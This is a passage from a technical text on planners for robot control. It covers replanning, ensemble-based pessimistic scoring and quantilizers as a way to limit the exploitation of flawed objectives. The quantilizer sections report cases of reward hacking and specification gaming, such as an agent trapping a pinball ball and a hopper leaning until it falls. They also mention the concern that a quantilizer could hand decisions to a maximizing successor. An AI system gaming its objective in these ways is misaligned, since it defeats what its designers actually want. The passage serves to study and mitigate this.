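A natural reply is that MPC replans after every action, so a mistaken plan should last only one cycle.

Replanning from the measured state can correct for errors in the predicted state. Suppose a trolley is 4 metres from its mark and moves only 80% as far as the model predicts. If each command is meant to cover the whole remaining distance, that distance falls to 0.8 metres, then 0.16, then about 0.03, even though the model never improves.

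If the planner's map shows a doorway where there is a wall, the trolley stops at the wall and measures its position correctly. The plan through the doorway still has the lowest cost, so the planner chooses it again in every later cycle. A wrong objective is worse in one respect, because feedback makes the machine better at pursuing it. If someone enters the target as 5 metres instead of 4, replanning reliably takes the trolley to the wrong place.

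Replanning also raises the chance that a rare error affects the selected plan at least once. With the simulator fault above and 100 candidates, a faulty plan is selected in 9.5% of cycles, and the chance of this happening at least once in 40 cycles is 98%. If the fault does not appear in the next batch, the machine executes only one bad action, which may be harmless for a slow trolley but not for an arm striking a puck.

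Zhang and Li's results fit this distinction. On PointMaze, most of the ranking error came from the predictor. When Zhang and Li scored real outcomes instead of predicted ones, the regret of the top-scored final candidate fell from 61% to 6% of a random pick's. On Push-T it fell only from 58% to 53%, so most of the error there came from the distance used as the objective. With JEPA-WM and the large search, replanning raised success by 13.9 percentage points on PointMaze but only 0.7 on Push-T. With DINO-WM the gains were closer, at 10.4 and 7.0 points, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

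Some of the benefit of replanning can also come from the extra search. With the small search, replanning raised JEPA-WM's success on Push-T from 12.5% to 36.1%, but it used six times as many candidates per episode. When Zhang and Li gave both methods the same total number of candidates, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes (48.6%) and replanning in 52 (36.1%).

Correcting a persistent error requires changing the model or the objective, or making the planner rely less on uncertain predictions. In the puck task, Dierking and colleagues changed the model by narrowing the friction range after each shot. Measuring the puck's position again would not have corrected the friction error.

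## Scoring plans pessimistically

A planner can rely less on uncertain predictions by adding a penalty to the cost of any plan whose outcome is hard to predict. Most methods estimate how wrong the model may be about each plan by training several models on the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ.

### Randomness and ignorance

A plan's outcome can be hard to predict for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as gusts of wind, and remains no matter how much data the model is trained on. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and more data would reduce it.

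Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, separated the two in a planner called PETS. It uses five neural networks, each of which predicts a mean for the next state and a variance that represents randomness. Each network learns from its own resampled copy of the data, in which some records repeat and others are missing. The networks learn nearly the same function where data are plentiful, but their predictions diverge far from the data, where little constrains them. Such a group of models is an *ensemble*, and the spread of its predictions is its *disagreement*.

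To carry uncertainty along a rollout, PETS starts 20 copies of the current state, called particles, for each candidate plan. At every step, each particle moves to a random draw from one network's prediction. In one version of PETS, each particle keeps the same network throughout, so the planner can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one network's particles end at 1 and 3 metres, and another's at 5 and 7. The variance within each network is 1, which measures randomness. The networks' averages, 2 and 6, have a variance of 4, which measures ignorance. The other version picks a new network for each particle at every step, which hides part of the ignorance because no network's bias can build up over the whole rollout.

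A planner can track uncertainty with a covariance instead of particles. *K-PWM* (2026) describes an MPPI planner that starts from an estimate of the current state and its covariance, updates the covariance along each rollout and adds a penalty based on it.

### Scoring rules

Let $J_m$ be a plan's cost according to member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ models. The average over members is $\bar J$, and the disagreement is the standard deviation

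$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (J_m - \bar J)^2}$$

Suppose five models score two plans. They give Plan A costs of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 14, and Plan B costs of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. Plan A has the lower average cost, but the models agree much more closely on Plan B. The table applies the main scoring rules to both plans, and a lower score is better.

| Rule | Formula | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
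| Average | $\bar J$ | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Mean plus disagreement, $\kappa = 1$ | $\bar J + \kappa s$ | 10.00 | 8.63 |
| Worst member | $\max_m J_m$ | 14.00 | 9.00 |
| Average of the worst tail (CVaR), worst 2 of 5 | $\frac{1}{k}\sum$ of the $k$ highest $J_m$ | 9.00 | 8.50 |
| Exponential risk, $\theta = 0.5$ | $\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\!\big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e^{\theta J_m}\big)$ | 10.83 | 8.10 |

The average favours Plan A and all the other rules favour Plan B. Plan A has a disagreement of 4 and Plan B of 0.63, so with the second rule the choice flips at

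$$\kappa = \frac{8 - 6}{4 - 0.63} = 0.59$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) ranges from the plain average, when $k = M$, to the worst member, when $k = 1$. In this example, it switches to Plan B when $k$ drops from 3 to 2. The exponential rule covers the same range as $\theta$ grows from zero, and switches to Plan B at about $\theta = 0.19$. For small $\theta$ it is close to $\bar J + \theta s^2/2$, so it penalizes the variance, whereas the second rule penalizes the standard deviation.

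CEM can rank candidates by any of these scores. MPPI can use them too, since Honda allows penalty terms in the MPPI cost. Under the second rule, a candidate's weight is proportional to $e^{-\bar J/\lambda}\,e^{-\kappa s/\lambda}$, so lowering the temperature $\lambda$ makes the weights more sensitive to both cost and disagreement.

A pessimistic planner has to combine the members' costs before it computes the weights. If it instead treats each member's rollout as a separate sample, the plan's total weight depends on the average of $e^{-J_m/\lambda}$. This is the exponential rule with $\theta = -1/\lambda$, which is optimistic. At $\lambda = 1$, it gives Plan A a score of 4.22, below its average cost of 6.

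### Why averaging is not pessimistic

PETS searched with CEM and scored each plan by the plain average over its particles. On a simulated running cheetah, it needed an eighth as many samples as one leading model-free method and 1/125 as many as another. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on three of the four tasks. Changing how uncertainty was carried forward made only a minor difference, so most of the gain seems to have come from better models.

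An average ignores disagreement between the models, so Plan A would get the same score if all five gave it a cost of 6. Averaging can still reduce model exploitation, because independent errors partly cancel. In the earlier example with normal errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans had an average true value of 2.29, and its score was too high by the same amount on average. Averaging five models with independent errors raises the selected plan's average true value to 2.96 and reduces the excess to 0.59.

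But models that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all five models, the excess is 1.54, and it would still be 1.32 with infinitely many models.

### Robust cross-entropy planning

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) averaged predicted rewards over the ensemble but used the worst member for safety. At each step of a rollout, their planner takes the highest constraint cost that any member predicts, and it sums these costs, giving later steps less weight. The worst member can change from step to step, so the total can be higher than any single member's. The planner then selects as elites the highest-reward candidates among those that satisfy the constraints. If no candidate does, it keeps those with the lowest constraint cost.

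They tested it on simulated robots that had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards or touching vases. Each planner learned during the test, and the table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Robust CEM | Ordinary CEM | Random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
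| Car, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner earned slightly less reward. The worst-member rule may not explain all the improvement, because the ordinary CEM planner also handled constraints differently. It subtracted a penalty for violations from the reward, so a high enough reward could outweigh a predicted violation.

### MOPO and MOReL

Two methods from the same year applied pessimism to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The agent trains its policy inside a learned model and collects no new data that could correct the model's errors.

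Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward $r$ for taking action $u$ in state $x$:

$$\tilde r(x,u) = r(x,u) - \kappa\, e(x,u)$$

If $e$ is an upper bound on the model's error everywhere and $\kappa$ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model cannot exceed its real return. The policy with the best penalized return then has a real return at least as high as any other policy's real return minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The factor of two arises because the model may underestimate the other policy's return by as much as its penalty, and the method also subtracts the penalty.

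Nobody has such a bound for a neural network. MOPO used the largest standard deviation predicted by any member of its ensemble, which estimates randomness rather than disagreement among the members. Later methods of this kind typically use disagreement, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the approach to train policies for real robots.

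MOPO had a higher average score than the same kind of method without a penalty on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets. The exception was a hopping-robot dataset that mixed expert and weaker behaviour, where MOPO scored 23.7 and the unpenalized method scored 56.0. Copying the recorded behaviour scored 111.9 on that dataset.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a hard limit. If the largest difference between any two of the four models' predictions exceeds a threshold, the simulated run moves to a halt state and gets a reward of $-\kappa$ at every later step. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy briefly enter an uncertain region and come back. Without the halt state, performance on three of the four simulated robots often collapsed after a few hundred training steps, as the policy learned to exploit the model. Learning was stable with the halt state, and the return in the pessimistic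 model never exceeded the real return by much.

### Recent planners with uncertainty penalties

In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) added a disagreement penalty to an MPPI planner for simulated humanoids. The planner looks only a few steps ahead and uses an ensemble of *critics*, networks that estimate the expected reward after those steps. The penalty is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates multiplied by a factor between 0 and 0.5. This factor rises when disagreement is high compared with recent values.

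Removing the penalty from the complete method cut the average return from 466 to 296 on a hurdles task and from 387 to 206 on a difficult balancing task. The success rate fell from 19% to zero on both tasks. Each average comes from three training runs, and the returns with the penalty had standard deviations of 200 and 255, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The planner collects its own training data, so the penalty may have helped by changing what the networks learned.

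Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found no such benefit. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could only partly observe. The planner chose among 50 candidate plans by their predicted final distance from the goal plus a weighted risk term. Wang changed the risk term, kept the model and planner the same, and ran 200 episodes per setting.

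| Risk term | Collisions, weight 0 | Collisions, weight 1 | Collisions, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past episodes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Shortest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes, which could be chance. But the disagreement term clearly did not help, and the other three terms did. Wang argues that disagreement is high where motion is hard to predict, whereas collisions happen near obstacles, and the correlation between the two was only 0.11. Avoiding unpredictable areas could also push the robot towards obstacles in narrow corridors.

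The planner's basic cost also had no term for collisions, so its objective was wrong, and caution about the model cannot fix that. Wang limits the finding to partly observed settings with abrupt costs, and says that disagreement penalties work better when the robot can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth.

A planner can instead penalize uncertainty according to its possible consequences. The MPPI planner in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) draws a region around each predicted state, sized to match the model's measured errors, and adds 1,000 to the cost whenever the region overlaps an unsafe area. Its general penalty on uncertainty is much smaller, so it can still choose a plan through unpredictable but open ground.

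### Exploiting the uncertainty estimate

A pessimistic planner still selects the plan with the best score, but the score now includes an estimate of uncertainty that can itself be wrong. If a plan's real cost exceeds the ensemble's average by $\varepsilon$, it exceeds the pessimistic score by $\varepsilon - \kappa s$, where $\kappa s$ is the penalty. The chosen plan's real cost cannot exceed its score if the penalty covers the error for every candidate. But if the penalty is too small for a few candidates, selection favours them, as it favours any plan whose cost is underestimated.

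Suppose the earlier example also has a Plan C. All five models give it a cost of 7, but its real cost is 20, perhaps because the training data never included a wall that now blocks the way. A planner that uses the plain average picks Plan A. Once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.25, the penalty raises Plan A's cost above Plan C's, and the planner picks Plan C. The worst-member rule and the CVaR and exponential settings in the table also pick Plan C. Raising $\kappa$ further only increases the penalized cost of plans on which the models disagree.

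Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement by chance. If five models' predictions for a plan are independent draws from a normal distribution, their sample standard deviation is less than half the true value 9% of the time, and less than 15% of the true value about once in 1,000 plans. A planner that compares thousands of equally uncertain plans will therefore find some that look almost certain.

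Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well ensemble disagreement tracks prediction error when a policy exploits the model. They trained policies in a model without any penalty, kept the five whose real returns fell furthest below the predicted ones, and replayed those policies' model-generated steps in the true simulator. For a running cheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the real prediction error was 0.61, compared with 0.82 on ordinary data from other policies. For a hopping robot it was 0.79 in both cases. Disagreement was still informative on plans that exploited the model, but for the cheetah it was less reliable on these plans, where a penalty matters most. A planner that also selects for low disagreement, which these policies were not trained to do, could weaken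 the correlation further.

Checking for unfamiliar states might catch plans on which the ensemble wrongly agrees. The CEM planner in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) penalizes each predicted state by how badly a separate network reconstructs it, because reconstruction error tends to be higher for states unlike the training data. But the model may still predict an unfamiliar state well, and Lu and colleagues found that good penalties track prediction error more closely than they track distance from the data. The planner can also exploit errors in the novelty score itself.

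### The cost of caution

A penalty also makes the planner reject good plans that are unfamiliar. Suppose one of the five models is right about Plans A and B, and each is equally likely to be right. For simplicity, let Plan B always cost 8. A pessimistic planner that keeps choosing Plan B incurs a cost of 8 each time and never finds out which model is right. Trying Plan A once costs 6 on average and reveals which plan has the lower cost. The planner can then keep that plan, for an average cost of 4.8 from then on. This reasoning fails if the bad outcome is a broken robot, because the planner does not get a second attempt.

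For this reason, some planners that need to explore give disagreement the opposite sign. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses it as a bonus in a CEM planner, so that the planner seeks out actions whose results it cannot predict. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) uses a single weight that rewards disagreement when positive and penalizes it when negative. A bonus works only if it measures what the model has yet to learn, because a planner that sought out randomness would keep returning to it without learning anything.

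Whether a planner should be pessimistic depends partly on whether its mistakes will show up in new data. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) uses an MPPI planner both to act and to produce examples for training a policy. When the planner acts, it averages over the ensemble. It adds a disagreement penalty only when it produces examples, because those plans are not executed and new data won't reveal their errors. The complete method matched its predecessor's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps, but it included several other changes. Evers and colleagues make the penalty optional because tasks respond to it differently. They cite another recent method for which pessimism was critical on humanoid tasks but could hurt on a standard set of simpler ones.

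### How κ should change with n

The error in the winner's favour grows with the number of candidates $n$, so the penalty should grow too. Jia and colleagues put this error at about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ when the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal. This suggests raising $\kappa$ slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

The table gives $\kappa$ for two possible targets, assuming that $s$ is the true standard deviation of each plan's error. The first value makes the winner's score correct on average in the earlier example, where value and error vary equally. The second makes the penalty cover the errors of all $n$ candidates with 95% probability.

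| Candidates $n$ | $\kappa$ for a score that is correct on average | $\kappa$ to cover every candidate's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 4.41 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the first figure by about half and the second by about a third. The value of $\kappa$ affects the choice only when some plans are more uncertain than others, and a high $\kappa$ then also excludes more of the good plans.

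The right $\kappa$ also depends on how a method measures disagreement. Evers and colleagues divide the variance by the number of estimates, which gives the uncertainty of the average instead of the spread of the members. With five members, a $\kappa$ of 1 applied to the spread is equivalent to a $\kappa$ of 2.24 applied to this smaller figure. They acknowledge that their figure understates the uncertainty, because the estimates share networks and are therefore not independent.

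These calculations assume that the candidates do not depend on the errors. CEM breaks this assumption because each round draws new plans near the ones that scored well, including those that scored well because of errors. An engineer would therefore have to check $\kappa$ against real outcomes whenever the amount of search changes.

No value of $\kappa$ protects against plans like Plan C, where the models agree but are wrong. If one candidate in 1,000 is like this, increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 raises the chance of including one from 9.5% to 63%. Drawing fewer candidates lowers that risk.

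## Elite and weighted planners compared with quantilizers

Drawing fewer candidates protects a planner from wrongly scored plans, even when nobody knows which plans those are. A *quantilizer* guarantees this kind of protection. It ranks the plans in a trusted *base distribution* by score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With $q = 1$ it samples from the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

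Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Taylor was concerned with AI systems whose objectives leave out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

### The guarantee

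Let $Q(U)$ be the probability of plan $U$ under the base distribution. The quantilizer picks it with probability

$$P(U) = \begin{cases} Q(U)/q & \text{if } U \text{ is in the best fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is a fraction, not the density from the MPPI derivation. If several plans tie at the cutoff, the quantilizer keeps just enough of their probability to bring the total to $q$. With or without ties, no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

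Now let $h(U) \ge 0$ be any harm that the score ignores. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] = \sum_U P(U)\,h(U) \;\le\; \sum_U \frac{Q(U)}{q}\,h(U) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[h]}{q}$$

A 0.01-quantilizer therefore causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the base. Nobody has to know what the harm is or which plans cause it, as long as it is small on average under the base. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, where the pick is very likely safe even if nobody has checked any particular apple.

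Let $h$ be the amount by which the score overstates a plan's true value, and let $k$ be the average of $h$ under the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected score minus $k/q$. A designer who can accept an average overstatement of $r$ can set $q = k/r$.

The proof fails if some plans are better than their scores, because $h$ is then negative for those plans. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows hidden benefits of up to $c$ per plan, which lowers the guaranteed value by a further $c(1-q)/q$. Suppose 90% of plans have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 90. The average hidden harm under the base distribution is zero, so the base looks harmless. But if the harmful plans have the best scores, a 0.1-quantilizer picks only those and loses 90 every time, the most the formula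 allows. MIRI lists as a weakness of quantilizers that they do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

### Why no other rule guarantees more

No selection rule with the quantilizer's guarantee can achieve a higher expected score. If a rule makes some plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base does, and all the harm comes from that plan, the rule causes more than $1/q$ times the base's harm. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore cap each plan's probability at $1/q$ times its base probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected score under this cap by giving the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches one.

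A rule that can pick a plan with zero probability under the base has no guarantee, because that plan's harm doesn't affect the base's average harm. When plans are continuous, every individual plan has zero probability, so a rule that always outputs one particular plan has no guarantee either. Carey notes in *When to use quantilization* that this includes rules that maximize the score plus a bonus for being likely under the base.

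Limiting the KL divergence is not enough either. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, selection made a one-in-a-billion error ten million times as likely, even though the divergence was only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence has $q = 0.86$ and makes no outcome more than 1.16 times as likely.

Carey also shows when a designer should prefer something else. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either maximizing the score or copying the base has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying the base has any guarantee. Every other rule makes some plan more likely than the base does and another less likely. A huge hidden harm in the first plan and an offsetting benefit in the second would leave the base's average unchanged but lower the rule's.

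### The cap for other planners

One argument covers every planner that executes one of its $n$ candidates. Suppose each candidate is a draw from $Q$, and the planner never picks any one of them with probability above $w$. Adding up over the $n$ candidates gives

$$P(U) \le n\,w\,Q(U)$$

This holds even if the candidates depend on one another. For best-of-$n$, $w$ is 1 and the cap is $n$, the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. If a planner runs one round of CEM and executes a random elite, $w$ is $1/(\rho n)$ and the cap is $1/\rho$.

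If a planner draws one MPPI candidate with probability proportional to its weight, the cap depends on the temperature and the range of costs $C$. A candidate gets the largest possible weight when its cost is $C$ lower than that of every other candidate.

| How the planner picks a plan | Cap on $P(U)/Q(U)$ | KL divergence from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | $1/q$ | $\ln(1/q)$ |
| Best-of-$n$, independent draws | $n$ | $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ |
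| Random elite from one round of CEM | $1/\rho$ | at most $\ln(1/\rho)$ |
| One MPPI candidate, drawn by weight | $\dfrac{n}{1 + (n-1)e^{-C/\lambda}}$ | at most the logarithm of the cap |
| Weighted average, or the mean of the elites | none in general | – |

With 1,000 candidates, the MPPI cap is 19.7 if costs range over $3\lambda$ and 957 if they range over $10\lambda$. On the AutoRally car, the penalty for leaving the track started at 10,000 and $\lambda$ was 12.5, so costs ranged over at least $800\lambda$. At that range, the temperature added no protection beyond the cap of $n$. A planner could enforce a cap of $1/q$ by raising $\lambda$ in each batch until no weight exceeds $1/(qn)$, which is 0.1 for 1,000 candidates and $q = 0.01$.

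Best-of-$n$ and the $1/n$-quantilizer can each raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of $n$ over the sampling distribution. The quantilizer applies the full factor to every plan in the top $1/n$, while best-of-$n$ comes close to it only for the very best plans. When $n$ is large, about 37% of best-of-$n$ winners fall outside the top $1/n$. If scores are normally distributed, the expected score is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for best-of-100 and 2.67 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

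In the earlier example of a rare simulator fault, one plan in a thousand gets a false bonus large enough to outscore every normal plan, and these faulty plans have an average true value of zero.

| $q$, or $1/n$ | Faulty plan picked: quantilizer | Faulty plan picked: best-of-$n$ | True value: quantilizer | True value: best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.5% | 2.43 | 2.27 |
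| 0.001 | 100% | 63% | 0.00 | 1.19 |

The quantilizer does better at first, but at $q = 0.001$ it picks only faulty plans. Best-of-1,000 still picks a normal plan whenever its batch contains no faulty ones.

### Executing an average

MPPI and CEM usually execute an average of the candidates, which need not be one of the candidates itself. In the earlier obstacle example, the average of routes to the left and right went into the obstacle. If the base consisted only of recorded drives that passed the obstacle safely, its harm would be zero, so a quantilizer would never hit the obstacle. A planner that averaged those drives still could.

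Averaging reduces the variance, so it can produce rare plans even with a Gaussian base. For a plan of 350 numbers, the plain average of 1,000 candidates is $10^{525}$ times as likely as a single draw to land very close to the centre. The expected harm from any danger confined to that region would grow by the same factor.

If the hidden harm is a convex function of the plan, the average plan causes no more harm than the candidates' average harm under the same weights, so the cap for a weighted draw still applies. Averages of similar plans may also be fine in practice. In Jia and colleagues' kitchen tests, averaging the nearest demonstrations solved more of the tasks that required movement than CEM did.

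### Repeated rounds and repeated steps

Each round of exact elite selection can make a plan at most $1/\rho$ times as likely as it was before, so $k$ rounds can make it at most $(1/\rho)^k$ times as likely. Five rounds with $\rho = 0.1$ can make a plan up to 100,000 times as likely, the same limit as a single quantilizer with $q = 0.00001$.

Real CEM refits a Gaussian after each round, so this figure is not an upper bound for it. In the earlier one-dimensional example, five rounds make some plans about 6,500 times as likely as under the base, well below 100,000. In the version with ten numbers, the factor is about $10^{41}$. Mixing elites helped CEM there, but it also produces combinations that the base would almost never draw, and the base's average harm does not show whether those combinations are safe.

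Repeating the choice over time has a similar effect, because a quantilizer that chooses independently at each of $T$ steps can make a sequence of actions $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as it is under the base. Suppose a vehicle crashes only if it steers hard left five times in a row, and the base steers hard left 10% of the time, independently at each step, so it crashes once in 100,000 sequences. If steering hard left scores slightly higher than the alternatives, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses step by step steers hard left every time and always crashes. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole sequences crashes at most once in 10,000.

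MIRI names repeated games as another setting where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. The problem arises when harm depends on a combination of actions, as it often does in collisions and falls. It disappears if harm adds up over independent steps, because each step then causes at most $1/q$ times its usual harm, and the total is bounded by the same factor.

A planner could keep the overall cap low by selecting only weakly at each step. To stay within a factor of 10 over ten steps, each step needs $q = 0.79$. For a controller that replans 40 times a second for ten seconds, each cycle needs $q = 0.994$, which leaves almost no selection. The planner could instead quantilize over entire policies, so that one random choice fixes how the machine will respond to everything it measures. Carey defines the options as entire policies for tasks with many steps. A policy drawn in advance can still react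 to feedback, but the planner no longer makes a new selection in every cycle.

### What makes a base trustworthy

A low cap gives little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. If one in five random perturbations makes a walking robot fall, a 0.1-quantilizer's upper bound on the probability of a fall is 200%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. Engineers choose Gaussian noise because it works well for search, and they would rarely want to execute a random draw from it.

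A warm start makes this problem worse, because the planner centres each new proposal on a plan it has already selected. In the earlier trolley example, the map shows a doorway where there is a wall. Once the plan goes through the false doorway, nearly every candidate around it does too, and even a planner that ignored the score would hit the wall. A reply in the discussion of *When to use quantilization* describes a similar problem in hiring. An employer could pick at random from the teachers whose results exceed a threshold, but if all the teachers in the pool already exploit the measure as far as they can, nothing limits how misleading their results are.

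According to MIRI, Taylor suggested weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it. For a robot, the base distribution could be a set of human demonstrations or a policy trained on them. Jia and colleagues started CEM from demonstrations, but this gives only the first round such a base, since later rounds sample from Gaussians fitted to the elites.

Human behaviour still has an unknown rate of rare failures. If 1,000 demonstrations contain no accident, the true accident rate could be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's accident rate is then guaranteed only to be at most 30%. A very accurate model of a person could also be a problem, because it might predict a single action with near certainty and leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from.

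### Experiments with demonstrations and learned policies

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the given score differed from the real goal. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by the given score, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. The baselines were imitation of all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the given score.

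| Task | Demonstrations | Given score | Real goal | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Hop forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

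The quantilizers had better real results than the reinforcement learner on all three tasks. On Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger $q$ gained little. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

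The clearest gain from quantilizing also came on a task that the guarantee does not cover, Hopper. The guarantee applies only to pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden reward has an upper limit. The amount of data may be one reason, since keeping 1% leaves 38 demonstrations for Hopper but only about four for pinball. The networks also only approximate the selected demonstrations, so they can take actions that no demonstrator took. On Hopper, the controller executed the average of the predicted movements at each joint, which the theorem does not cover. Carey adds that Mishra and colleagues had independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way of planning in a learned world model, without examining in much detail why it works.

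*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer version of best-of-$n$ on a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into actions. The experiment drew 75 candidates from the policy and scored them with a separate verifier. Soft selection then picked a candidate at random, with a probability that rose with its score, as in a weighted MPPI draw. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability rises and corresponds to $1/\lambda$.

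| Condition | Safe completion: best of 75 | Safe completion: soft | Violations: best of 75 | Violations: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive dynamics, $\beta = 16$ | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive dynamics, $\beta = 8$ | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Output noise, $\beta = 2$ | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without selection, the policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely and had violations in 10.3%. Very soft selection, with $\beta = 0.5$, lost most of the gain. Moderate selection was therefore best, but the value of $\beta$ reported as helpful differed between conditions by a factor of eight, so an engineer would need real outcomes to find the best value.

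### Turning the knob

Choosing $q$ for a quantilizer raises the same problem. With normally distributed scores and an average hidden loss of $k = 0.01$ under the base distribution, the guaranteed true value is 1.66 at $q = 0.1$. It peaks at 1.94 near $q = 0.027$, then falls to 1.67 at $q = 0.01$ and −6.63 at $q = 0.001$. A designer who does not know $k$ sees only the expected score, which keeps rising as $q$ shrinks.

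Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the simulator-fault example, halving $q$ from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the average true value from 1.68 to zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-$n$.

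The relationship between harm and score determines whether any value of $q$ works well. If only the most extreme scores come from harmful plans, a moderate $q$ captures many good plans and few harmful ones, although raising it too far admits mediocre plans and lowering it too far leaves only harmful ones. If every high-scoring plan is harmful, no $q$ helps, and the designer needs a better way to score plans.

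A planner could instead choose among all plans whose scores are within, say, 5% of the best. This avoids mediocre plans but gives up the cap, because a single faulty plan that scores far above the rest will be the only one in range.

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects to the amount of computation quantilizers need. The natural way to build one is to sample a generative model of human behaviour about $1/q$ times and keep the best sample. Ten bits of selection then take about a thousand samples, and Jermyn thinks training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation. Sampling more also produces stranger outputs, so any gain in power over the underlying model comes with a loss of safety.

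A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, not safer than the model they sample from. The reader thought an unsafe base model was the more important problem, and suggested that training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid the computation needed to draw many samples. That computation matters less for a robot planner, which already runs thousands of rollouts per cycle.

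The theorem allows single plans to be arbitrarily harmful as long as the average harm under the base distribution is small and hidden benefits are limited. Another reader said that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden harm of every action, but this condition is stronger than necessary. Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist, and this doubt applies to the average as well, because very rare and very large harms are the hardest to estimate from data.

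*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) leaves open whether methods that limit optimization can be made competitive. Researchers have not tested most of these methods in frontier AI systems, and the paper calls for more experiments to measure how much the added safety reduces performance.

Demski and Garrabrant also object that a quantilizer able to modify itself or build other agents has no particular reason to make its successor a quantilizer. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximizer would be a bizarre action under a human base, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it. The cap limits the probability of that choice to $1/q$ times its probability under the base, which is reassuring for one decision but much less so for a long series.

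## What happens when a planner is distilled into a policy

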